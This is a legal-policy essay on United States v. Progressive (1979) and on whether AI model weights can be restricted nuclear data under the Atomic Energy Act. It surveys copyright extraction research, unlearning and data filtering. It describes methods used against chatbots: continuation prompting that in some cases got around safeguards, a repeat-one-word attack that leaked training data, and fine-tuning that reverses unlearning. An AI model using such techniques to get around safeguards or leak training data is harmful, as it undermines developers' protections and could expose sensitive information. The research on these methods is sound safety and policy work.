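Warren was reluctant to issue the order. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to consider mediation by two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge. The mediators would have had ten days to work on the disputed passages. He issued the injunction after this last-minute plea failed, according to the news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

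### What counts as "reason to believe"

The editors said they wanted to help the country, and Knoll was "totally convinced" that publication would substantially benefit the United States. Their stated motive would have been a serious obstacle if the government had needed to prove intent to injure, as under section 2274(a). But section 2274(b) requires only "reason to believe", which lawyers usually take to depend on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the available facts, so the government can meet that standard even against a sincere editor.

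Warren found that the defendants had the mental state the Act requires, but he did not clearly say why. The next sentence of his opinion concerns how much of the data was already public, which bears only indirectly on how the editors had reason to believe it would be used. Zhang and Henderson argue that he assumed this mental state once the government had shown that the information could cause injury. If they are right, the requirement gives defendants very little protection, since the government is unlikely to sue over information it considers harmless.

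Warren's findings suggest a better explanation, though he did not spell it out. He found that DOE officials had twice told the editors, in detail, that publication would help other countries, which made it harder for the editors to say they had no reason to expect that. But if an official warning is enough to establish the required mental state, DOE can establish it by telephoning the writer. This also gives writers a reason not to consult the department, because a magazine that had printed the article without asking would have had a stronger defence.

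Warren also changed the wording of the test. The Act's test is whether the defendant has reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, but Warren asked whether publication "would injure" the country or give another nation an advantage. An editor could expect an article to be useful to foreign governments without having reason to believe that any of them will use it. Government lawyers denied that they had to prove the information would in fact be used to injure the United States.

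The finding is still defensible, because the Act does not require injury if a foreign nation will gain an advantage, and a magazine article is available to every country that wants a weapon. In a criminal trial, though, prosecutors would have to prove the editors' state of mind to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and two sentences from a judge would not be enough. The uncertainty extends to AI companies, since Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's published warnings about nuclear risk could count against it.

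### How the secret got out

In May the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the information was already public. Its best evidence was two government reports that officials had declassified by mistake and that had been available for several years in an open library at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. The magazine also submitted newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles that it argued revealed some or all of the concepts.

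Warren refused on June 15 in a second opinion, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He dismissed the press articles as speculation that mentioned many ideas without establishing which mattered. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, but he ruled that their accidental declassification did not put them in the public domain.

His reading of the Act is reasonable, because DOE also distinguishes a clerical error from a decision to declassify. His use of earlier cases is less convincing. He quoted *Knopf v. Colby* for the rule that only an official disclosure makes classified information public, but a government report on the open shelves of a government library looks very much like one. He also cited *Aspin v. Department of Defense*, but that was a freedom-of-information suit about what the government must hand over, so it has little bearing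 on when a judge may stop a publisher from publishing.

The defendants then asked the Supreme Court to make the appeals court hear their case sooner. The justices declined on July 2, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw (1979), because the defendants had proposed a slow timetable themselves and had taken 81 days to file their opening brief. The Court did not consider whether the injunction was lawful. Two justices dissented, and one wrote that appeals courts should review such orders without unnecessary delay.

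The appeals court heard arguments on September 13. On August 27, Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, had already sent a letter containing substantially the same restricted data to three members of Congress and several newspapers. DOE tried to warn every recipient. When *The Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley, seemed about to print the letter, the government got a restraining order from a California judge on September 15. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the known recipients, published it.

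On September 17, the government dropped the case and asked the courts to dissolve both orders. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists only of an entry dismissing the appeals on October 1. The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report on the dismissal, government lawyers still wanted to protect the secret court filings, some of which they considered more sensitive than the article. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the sealed material. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone. The defendants were left with about $250,000 in legal costs.

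DOE nevertheless told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act had been an effective legal mechanism. The courts had granted every order the department needed, but the orders did not keep the information secret. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Eric Fygi, DOE's deputy general counsel, replied that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases".

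### How much weight the ruling carries

Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which is meant to keep things as they are until a trial. He had to find that the government would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. He worked from written statements and concluded only that publication would "likely" violate section 2274(b), and the case never went to trial.

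A district court's ruling also does not bind other courts. Another judge, even in the same district, can decide whether to follow it based on how sound the reasoning seems. The House committee considered its value as precedent unclear. Parker (2009) writes in an encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that the opinion continues to provide precedent for future judicial decisions on classification. That is fair if "precedent" means an example that lawyers can cite, because Warren refused in 1980 to remove his orders from the record and judges have few other decisions to consult on using the Act against a publisher.

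The ruling's treatment of people outside the government is probably its most useful part for a new case. Warren applied section 2274 to a writer and editors who, as far as anyone showed, had never had access to classified documents, and he treated printing an article as communicating restricted data. He did not have to decide whether the Act can restrict a combination made entirely of public facts. The case also involved a finished manuscript that officials had read and marked passage by passage, so he did not have to consider something that might produce restricted data only when someone asked it the right question.

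## How weights hold information, and whether they contain what they can reproduce

Every training step adjusts all of a model's weights, so sentences on unrelated subjects affect the same billions of numbers, and none has its own place in the file. A reviewer therefore can't mark restricted passages in a weights file the way officials did in Howard Morland's manuscript.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on AI and copyright, describe storage in a model's weights as partial and overlapping. A fact can depend on many weights, each of which can also help represent many unrelated things. The file has no index, and researchers have no general way to list what a model has learned or find where a particular passage is stored.

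A file can still contain something that nobody can see in its bytes. People say that a JPEG file contains a photograph, for example, because a computer can display it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare models to JPEGs but admit that the comparison is imperfect. Any standard viewer turns a JPEG into the same picture without further input, but a language model needs a prompt, and it can answer the same prompt differently each time because it usually picks its words partly at random. Someone who doesn't know what to ask may never learn that a passage is there.

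The file also can't hold all the text the model was trained on. Ten trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, would take up 40 terabytes, nearly 300 times the size of the 140-gigabyte file described earlier. Training has to discard most of the wording and keep the regularities, such as grammar and facts that many documents repeat. Some passages still survive nearly word for word, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

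### Memorisation, synthesis and outside tools

A model can give a correct answer because it memorised one, because it worked one out, or because something outside the model supplied it.

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's strict definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This excludes most of what models do. For example, when ChatGPT drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, no such picture existed to copy, so it combined things it had learned about Darth Vader and about bicycle accidents.

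A model can also produce new facts by combining ones it learned. Suppose one training document gives the time a ferry leaves and another gives the length of the crossing. The model can state when the ferry arrives, though no document did. It is much less natural to say that the file contained the arrival time, because it contained two facts and an ability to add. If that counted as containing the answer, a pocket calculator would contain the answer to every sum.

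When a model uses outside tools, even less of its answer may come from the weights file. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release about a copyright case, describes how Google's Gemini chatbot searches the web in real time to answer questions about the news. A model can also write a program, run it and report the result. In both cases the weights determine what to look up or calculate, but the answer may never have been in the file.

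Memorisation is fairly easy to recognise in a long passage. Researchers usually look for a match of 50 tokens, a little over a sentence, because a model is very unlikely to produce that much identical text by chance. The test doesn't work for a single number or a short statement, which a model could have memorised, deduced or guessed. This limits what the experiments below can show about nuclear information, because they measure whether a model reproduces particular wording, and the definition of restricted data covers information in any wording.

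### How much text researchers have recovered

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books in more than 3,000 experiments. For each book, they took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process, which gave about 27,000 overlapping stretches for *The Great Gatsby*.

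The calculation multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

p = ∏ p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), for t = 51 to 100.

Training is designed to raise these same probabilities, which have to be very high for a whole passage to come out right. A model that gives every correct token a 90 percent chance has about a 0.5 percent chance of getting 50 in a row. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, which works out to about 87 percent per token.

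Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from the researchers' collection, but it had memorised some books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. For two books, the table gives the share of the text that lies in passages each model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel whose author, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta.

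| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
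| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The researchers kept supplying the correct preceding text when they measured the figures for *Harry Potter*, so those figures don't show that anyone could get the whole book out in one go. In a separate test, they gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and used no randomness in the choice of tokens. The model produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire book.

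Skill at guessing how sentences end is a very poor explanation for the high scores, judging by two controls. First, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of these novels, no passage came near the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Among the roughly 62,000 stretches they tested with each of the longer prompts, the likeliest had a probability about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Second, they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. From one such book, it could reproduce only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible.

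Those models were open-weight, and they were plain text-continuers without the safety training that chatbots get. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more. In the best run for each model, they recovered this much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

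| Model | Share recovered | Had to get around safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The book is an extreme case, since most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10 percent or less. The scores also can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its weights may contain far more of the book than it produced.

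Failing to extract a text from a model is poor evidence that the text is absent from its weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the problem to the papyrus scrolls buried by Vesuvius in 79 CE, which held their writing for centuries before scanners and machine learning made some of it legible. They say no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorised something it trained on.

### How much comes from the file and how much from the user

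Extraction always involves a prompt, and AI companies have argued that the prompt is largely responsible for the output. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI called the newspaper's prompting misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick must infringe copyright too, since measuring it precisely enough and decoding the digits in the right way would produce today's lead article.

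A harmless example helps show when he has a point. Suppose a model is trained on a cookbook that contains an 850-token page about baking bread.

In the first test, a user types 800 tokens of the page and the model correctly writes the last 50. The user has supplied 94 percent of the text, and the model may have produced the rest without having memorised it. If the page ends by repeating its list of ingredients, the model could have copied them from the prompt. If it ends with ordinary advice about letting bread cool, any model trained on many recipes might predict the wording. Repeating the test with a recipe published after the model's training would help distinguish these cases from memorisation. If the model finishes that recipe equally well, the first result is not evidence of memorisation.

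Now the user types only 25 tokens and the model generates the other 825. The prompt does little more than identify the page, and 97 percent of the text comes from the file. How reliably this works depends partly on the software running the model. If the model gives every correct token a 99 percent chance and the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of getting the whole page is 0.99⁸²⁵, or about one in 4,000. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same weights produce the page perfectly every time.

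A user can even get a memorised passage without supplying any of it. In late 2023, researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of it training data, including a near-exact biography of the fantasy author Holly Black. As Cooper and Grimmelmann recount, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200, and OpenAI then changed its systems to resist the technique. The prompt had nothing to do with Holly Black, so the biography must have come from the model's weights. The researchers couldn't, however, choose which training data they recovered.

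Cowen's toothpick is the opposite case. It is like pasting the whole bread recipe into a prompt and asking the model to repeat it. The model will do so whether or not the recipe was in its training data, and the file contributes only the ability to copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann demonstrated this by having ChatGPT repeat the opening narration of *Star Trek* and a parody about spices that they had just made up. It repeated both equally well.

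Cooper and colleagues varied prompts from 25 to 800 tokens and recovered more text with longer ones, but the gains levelled off and some passages were not recovered at any length tested. The model had partly memorised the books they were testing, so a longer prompt was presumably a better cue for memorised text and not a replacement for text the model had not memorised.

The user also contributes the ability to recognize a correct answer. Someone who owns the cookbook can run the model 4,000 times and pick out the correct page, but someone without it can't tell which of the thousands of plausible recipes is right, except perhaps by trying them. Similarly, a government tester who already knows a secret can recognize it in the model's output, while a person trying to learn the secret may not be able to. A test that finds restricted information in one answer out of a thousand could therefore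 overstate how much the model would help an outsider, unless the outsider can check answers in some other way.

### Two copyright rulings that seem to disagree

Courts have begun to consider whether a model contains what it can reproduce, because copyright liability often depends on whether someone has made or distributed a copy. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave apparently opposite answers within a week.

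The Munich case was *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce without trick prompts. On November 11, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in OpenAI's models (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court thought it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail.

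The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the models stored probabilities and not text. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it found this irrelevant because copyright law treats reproduction broadly. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for the memorised lyrics were often close to 100 percent, which would be hard to explain as luck. The court also rejected the argument that users were responsible. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* explains that the court saw the output as largely controlled by the model and its parameters.

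The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. If the weights hold the lyrics, the storage ban appears to cover the weights themselves.

Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court mistook training for copying by giving legal weight to memorisation that is only a by-product. This is a serious objection to treating every model as a copy of its training data, but it is weaker when the model recites a lyric on request, whatever the developer intended. OpenAI appealed the ruling. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, the appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same court largely ruled for GEMA in a similar suit against the music generator Suno. The Suno ruling was not final either.

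The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Justice Joanna Smith ruled on November 4 that training changes the weights but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The judges were answering different questions, so this does not flatly contradict the Munich ruling. The Munich court had before it lyrics that the model had produced. Getty, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out, never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" in a special statutory sense, because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright. Smith rejected that reading. Her statement about storage concerns one image model and rests on evidence that neither side disputed on this point, so it only weakly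 supports a general claim that weights don't contain anything.

The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes a Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Burges Salmon expects a key question to be whether an article must store an actual copy to count as an infringing copy. Even if Getty wins, the ruling might not cover every version of the model. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the web version runs on servers abroad, so the weights enter Britain only when someone downloads them.

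The European Union's highest court may not soon settle whether weights contain what they can reproduce. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court on November 3 to treat questions about training as hypothetical in *Like Company v Google*, its first generative AI case, and warned that his own views on them were partly provisional. American courts have mostly avoided the issue too. In Kadrey's suit against Meta, the judge discussed memorisation only as a risk to the market for books and did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

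### Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument

Cooper and Grimmelmann think that under American law a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. Their argument rests on the Copyright Act, which defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", either directly or with the help of a machine. A DVD meets that definition although nobody can watch a film by looking at the disc. If a computer can get a novel out of a weights file, the file meets it too, even though the novel shares its storage with millions of other things.

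They add that the information must have been in the file before anyone asked for it. A model that completes a newspaper article supplies words that were not in the prompt, so those words must come from the file. This part of the argument is about how models work, so it applies under any statute. It is also an answer to the common defence that models store only statistical correlations, because a correlation can be so specific that it amounts to a passage of text.

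Whether the weights are then a "copy" depends much more on the statute. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music they played, because they formed part of a machine. Congress changed the law the following year. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat the ruling as a mistake that copyright law has overcome, but it also shows that a court can understand what a device does and still decide that the existing statute doesn't cover it.

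Another objection comes from the Copyright Act, which lets courts seize infringing copies and, separately, articles "by means of which" someone can make copies, such as printing plates and film negatives. A model might belong only in the second group. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the groups overlap, because a negative is obviously also a copy of the photograph. The comparison works for memorised text but would not work for something the model could only synthesise, and they don't claim that it would. They also take no position on whether memorisation is illegal, since a copy can still be fair use.

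### Whether developers can take information out

A developer can't delete a passage from a model's weights as they would from an ordinary file, because its traces are spread over billions of numbers that the model also uses for other tasks. Many developers instead train the model to refuse or filter its answers. Both measures leave the information in the weights, so neither protects it once people can download them.

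Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge from a model. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their method scrambled a model's internal calculations when it processed such material. One small model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about a point.

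In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues took models that had undergone this unlearning and recovered most of their hazardous abilities by training them further on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects. Those examples could not have taught the models biology, so nearly all of the information must still have been in the weights, and the unlearning had mainly blocked access to it.

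Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions.

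Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found. Nuclear information is also harder to filter, because a filter removes documents and a model can synthesize a statement that appeared in none of them. To prevent that, a developer might have to remove much of ordinary physics and engineering, which would make the model worse at work that nobody wants to restrict. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change a model that people have already downloaded.

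## Whether the statutory definition reaches weights

No court has decided whether an AI model's weights can be restricted data. DOE's classification rules do not mention AI models, and the department has published no position. In July 2026 the law firm Paul Weiss described a patchwork of executive orders and export directives for AI, with "no overarching set of federal regulations". The remaining guide is the wording of the Act and of Part 1045, which suggests different answers for a model that memorised a secret and a model that could only derive one.

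### Data, or something that contains data

Section 11(y) covers data "concerning" weapons and nuclear materials, and a reader can learn nothing about either from the numbers in a weights file alone. It therefore helps the government little that the file is data in the everyday computing sense. DOE's glossary uses "all information concerning" where the Act uses "all data concerning", which suggests that the department takes "data" to mean content that could inform somebody rather than any string of digits.

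A weights file fits better into DOE's other category, matter. The Code of Federal Regulations defines matter to include electronic copies of information and any representation of data "regardless of physical form or characteristics". Matter is classified if it contains or reveals classified information, so a file does not have to be readable to be classified. An encrypted report on a weapon, for example, looks like random bytes but still contains the information for anyone with the key.

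"Reveals" may reach further than "contains". A metal part machined to a secret design could reveal that design even with no text on it, because anyone with calipers can measure it. The government could argue that prompting a model is like measuring the part. The comparison is fair for a passage the model has memorised, but weaker for information the model has to derive, because calipers only measure dimensions the part already has.

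The distinction between data and its container matters less in a prosecution than in DOE's classification decisions. Section 2274 covers items "involving or incorporating" restricted data, so prosecutors would not have to show that the weights are restricted data, only that the file incorporates some. DOE officials decide whether a piece of information is restricted and then whether a particular document or file contains it, so they could not sensibly classify a model without first identifying restricted information in it.

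### Whether a general model "concerns" weapons

The word "concerning" is broad, but a general-purpose model covers almost every subject. If the file as a whole had to be about nuclear weapons, hardly any model's weights would qualify as Restricted Data.

DOE treats a 900-page report as restricted if even one paragraph is restricted, and the report stays restricted until an authorised person removes that paragraph. By the same logic, one memorised restricted passage could make a weights file classified matter, regardless of what else the model had learned.

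The word "concerning" is harder to apply to an ability. A model that is good at physics could help with weapon physics, so its skill concerns weapons in a loose sense, as does a university course in fluid dynamics. Part 1045 presumes that mathematics, physics and engineering are unclassified. DOE could hardly keep that presumption while restricting a model's weights because the model is good at those subjects. A model deliberately trained for weapon design would be different, since the choice of training material would itself concern weapons.

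### Who checks, and against what

Section 11(y) excludes data that the Department of Energy (DOE) has declassified. To apply the exclusion, someone has to compare a specific statement from the model with DOE's classification guides, which developers generally cannot see. DOE does publish a handbook that helps people reviewing government documents spot possible restricted data from subject areas and key words, but DOE warns that the handbook "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified". A developer could search its training text for the key words but not its model's weights, which are stored as numbers.

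Models also generate false statements, and a false statement about weapon design arguably falls within the definition because the Act does not require data to be correct. Part 1045 reduces this problem, since DOE can classify new information only if its release would pose an undue risk, and a design that does not work will often pose little risk. But if DOE publicly identified which of a model's answers were false, it would help readers find the true ones.

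The Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to sign any determination to classify privately generated information. A model can express the same information in countless answers, so one determination would have to cover all of them. The public notice that follows could leave out the details, but if it named a downloadable model, readers would learn where to find the information.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions and to tell developers how to test for them. They point out that a few big companies may manage by talking privately with officials, but smaller developers will need a proper process.

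### Four cases

The next table shows where the restricted information would be in four cases, and who would decide that it was restricted.

| Case | Where the information is | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on restricted data under a government contract | The training data, and possibly the weights | DOE's classification staff |
| A model that memorised a leaked government passage | The training data and the weights | DOE's classification staff |
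| A model that combines declassified facts into something nobody had disclosed | The output | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| An agent that works out the answer with tools | The output, logs and calculated results | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary |

**Training under a government contract.** The NNSA's laboratories are already working towards this. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes Chandler, a prototype language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained together without giving each other their documents. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. The software then averages the three sets of weights, in the simplest version by

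θ_new = (θ_Sandia + θ_Los Alamos + θ_Livermore) / 3,

and sends the result back to all three for the next round.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson 2026) describes an effort to "share the model without sharing the data". The team started from public models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 family, and used two sets of text. The first, used to compare federated training with ordinary training, was about 2 billion tokens of public research papers from January 2024 onwards. These papers were too recent to be in the Llama models' training data, which ended in December 2023. The second set came from the laboratories and initially included about 150 million tokens from Sandia.

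The project's aim is poor evidence of an official view that weights do not contain the data behind them. Neither account describes the laboratories' text as restricted data. All three laboratories can lawfully hold restricted data, so they could exchange the weights even if the weights were restricted too. They also signed a memorandum of understanding on transferring weights. Sandia Lab News reports that research will continue into making sure the model does not memorise the data, which would hardly be necessary if weights could not hold it.

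Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that funds the project, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified datasets. The agency can then largely avoid deciding whether the weights meet the statutory definition, because Part 1045 requires protection for matter awaiting review. Staff could handle the whole weights file as Secret Restricted Data without showing that it contained any secret. The Code of Federal Regulations separately requires a review of output from a classified computer system if the output is marked as restricted data and nobody with the right authority has already checked it.

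The laboratories can also let a model read classified documents without training it on them. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a chat tool called Terrier on its classified network that finds historic weapons documents for researchers. If a model only reads the documents when someone asks a question, its weights stay the same, and staff can cut off its access later. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon was discussing plans in March 2026 to let AI companies train models on classified data, which models could previously read but not learn from. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but that would not settle whether the resulting weights were classified.

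Suppose someone posts part of a restricted government report online, a developer collects it with other web data for training, and the finished model can recite it from a short prompt. This is the strongest case for restricting the weights of a private company's model. The passage was restricted before the leak and remains so. Because government employees wrote it, it is not privately generated, and DOE would not need the Secretary's signature. And because the model can recite the passage, its weights contain it about as clearly as weights can contain anything.

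Under Part 1045, a classifier can use a marked source document to classify new material that paraphrases or restates it, so the model would not have to recite the passage exactly. Rewording that might defeat a copyright claim would not prevent classification, though it would make it harder to show that the model had learned the passage rather than deduced it.

DOE might still take no action over the weights. The original passage would be on the web, and the developer's stored training text would be a much clearer example of classified matter than the weights. A developer who did not know about the passage would also have a good defense to a criminal charge. If DOE publicly demanded the model's withdrawal, it would confirm that something in the model was genuine.

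**A new combination of declassified facts.** Suppose the model learned two declassified facts from separate documents and, in answering a question, combines them into a statement nobody has published. Under the rule on classification by association, the statement could be restricted even though both facts are public.

On the born-classified reading, the statement could be restricted data as soon as the model writes it. It is much harder to argue that the weights were restricted before anyone asked, because information is born classified when somebody creates it, and nobody had yet created the statement. If the ability to join two facts were enough, the file would be restricted because of every sensitive conclusion that could follow from its contents, even those nobody ever asks for. DOE could not review a file on that basis, because the list of possible conclusions is endless.

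The government's best reply would probably be classification by compilation. That argument might fit a model trained on a hand-picked library of nuclear papers. It fits a general model badly, because the developer collected as much text as possible on every subject and did not select or arrange it with weapons in mind.

Someone would also have to determine who generated the statement. Part 1045 defines a person to include individuals, companies and governments, and an AI model is none of these. If a user abroad runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the user seems to have produced the statement. The developer only published the weights, perhaps months earlier.

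The weights may contribute even less when the model is an agent with tools. An agent might find some papers, write a program, run it on a rented computer and report a result that nobody has published. The result would be in the agent's report, the program's output and the logs, all of which could be classified matter. The weights would have supplied the skill to choose the papers and write the program, and another company's model might have got the same result.

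If the weights were restricted because the agent needed them, it would be hard to explain why the rented computer was not. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes how supercomputers at the government's own national laboratories generate new data through detailed simulations, including simulations of weapons effects. The results and the files on the machine may be classified, but the machine is not restricted data because of what it can calculate. Zhang and Henderson list agents like this separately from models with information embedded in their weights, and leave open when the agents' synthesis becomes born classified.

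### Open weights and filtered models

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights might be born secret if nuclear information is embedded in them "in a way that can be retrieved publicly". If something could stop the model from communicating that information, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret. They think this distinguishes open-weight models, which are extremely difficult to filter, from closed-weight models, whose developers can check each answer before a user sees it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight AI, also says that users can easily bypass built-in safeguards.

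Zhang and Henderson's test usefully concentrates on models from which the public could actually get the information, but it would make a file's legal status depend on something outside the file. Suppose a closed-weight model's filter works on Monday, fails on Tuesday when a user finds a way around it, and works again on Wednesday after a repair. The weights are identical on all three days, yet they would apparently become restricted on Tuesday. They would remain restricted after the repair, because restricted data stays restricted until an authorised official declassifies it.

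DOE treats a report as equally restricted in a locked safe or on a park bench. The lock affects only whether anyone has disclosed it. Encryption is a partial exception, since agencies do send well-encrypted secrets over ordinary networks. But a filter is separate from the weights and does not encrypt them, so a thief who copied the file would get the weights without the filter.

It would probably make more sense to give both files the same status and look at what each developer has communicated. Section 2274 punishes communicating restricted data, or something that incorporates it. A developer who publishes the weights communicates whatever they contain, while one who runs a well-filtered service does not. The practical result is close to Zhang and Henderson's, but the legal status of the weights doesn't change from day to day. However, the closed-weight developer could be holding classified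 matter on commercial servers run by people without clearances, and a court might prefer Zhang and Henderson's version for that reason alone.

Both versions need some standard for how easily a user must be able to get the information out. If each attempt has a probability p of producing it, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000. No point on this curve is an obvious legal threshold. Further training makes the line even harder to draw. A little of it can restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove, but a user who trains the model on enough nuclear text is adding information, and the original developer should not be held responsible for that.

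### Whether part of a file can be restricted

Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be born secret. Part 1045 lets officials mark parts of a document separately only if they are "reasonably segregable," as paragraphs and sentences are. Individual weights are not, because each one is used for many unrelated subjects.

Even if researchers could pick out the right weights, classifying only those would be odd. They would reveal nothing on their own, because a model needs the rest of the file to produce any text.

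There is a better way to divide a file if someone has taken a public model and trained it further, as the NNSA's laboratories did with Llama. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other:

Δ = θ_trained − θ_public.

The difference Δ has a number for every weight and contains every change from the extra training. If the laboratories trained on restricted data, DOE could treat only Δ as sensitive, and not the public model. Some developers already store such changes in a small separate file, which the user adds to the original model. This separation is not possible for a model that learned a leaked passage during its original training, because there is no clean version to subtract.

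### Data and capability

The main argument against treating weights as Restricted Data is that Congress restricted data but not the capability to produce it. The Act controls capability through other provisions, such as licences for reactors and limits on nuclear help to other countries. Congress knew that equipment and expertise mattered but included neither in section 11(y).

Textbooks, computers and physicists can all help produce restricted data. A good physics textbook contains much of what a reader needs, and DOE presumes its contents are unclassified. A physicist who once designed weapons knows actual secrets, and the law controls what that physicist may tell other people but does not classify the physicist. If a model can only reason its way to restricted information, it seems more like the physicist than like a stolen report.

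Unlike a physicist, a model can be copied. A published model could give anyone the same help a physicist could, anywhere and at any time, and its developer could never get it back. These are good reasons to worry about capable models, but weaker reasons to read "data" as including capability, because they concern what the law should cover, and Congress could change the law.

Mark and Scher (2025), who favour strong controls, treat the Atomic Energy Act in *Governing AI R&D* as a precedent for a new system that would classify dangerous AI research. They argue that Congress would have to pass a law before agencies could run such a system or approve models for release. One reason they give is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over something of great economic or political importance.

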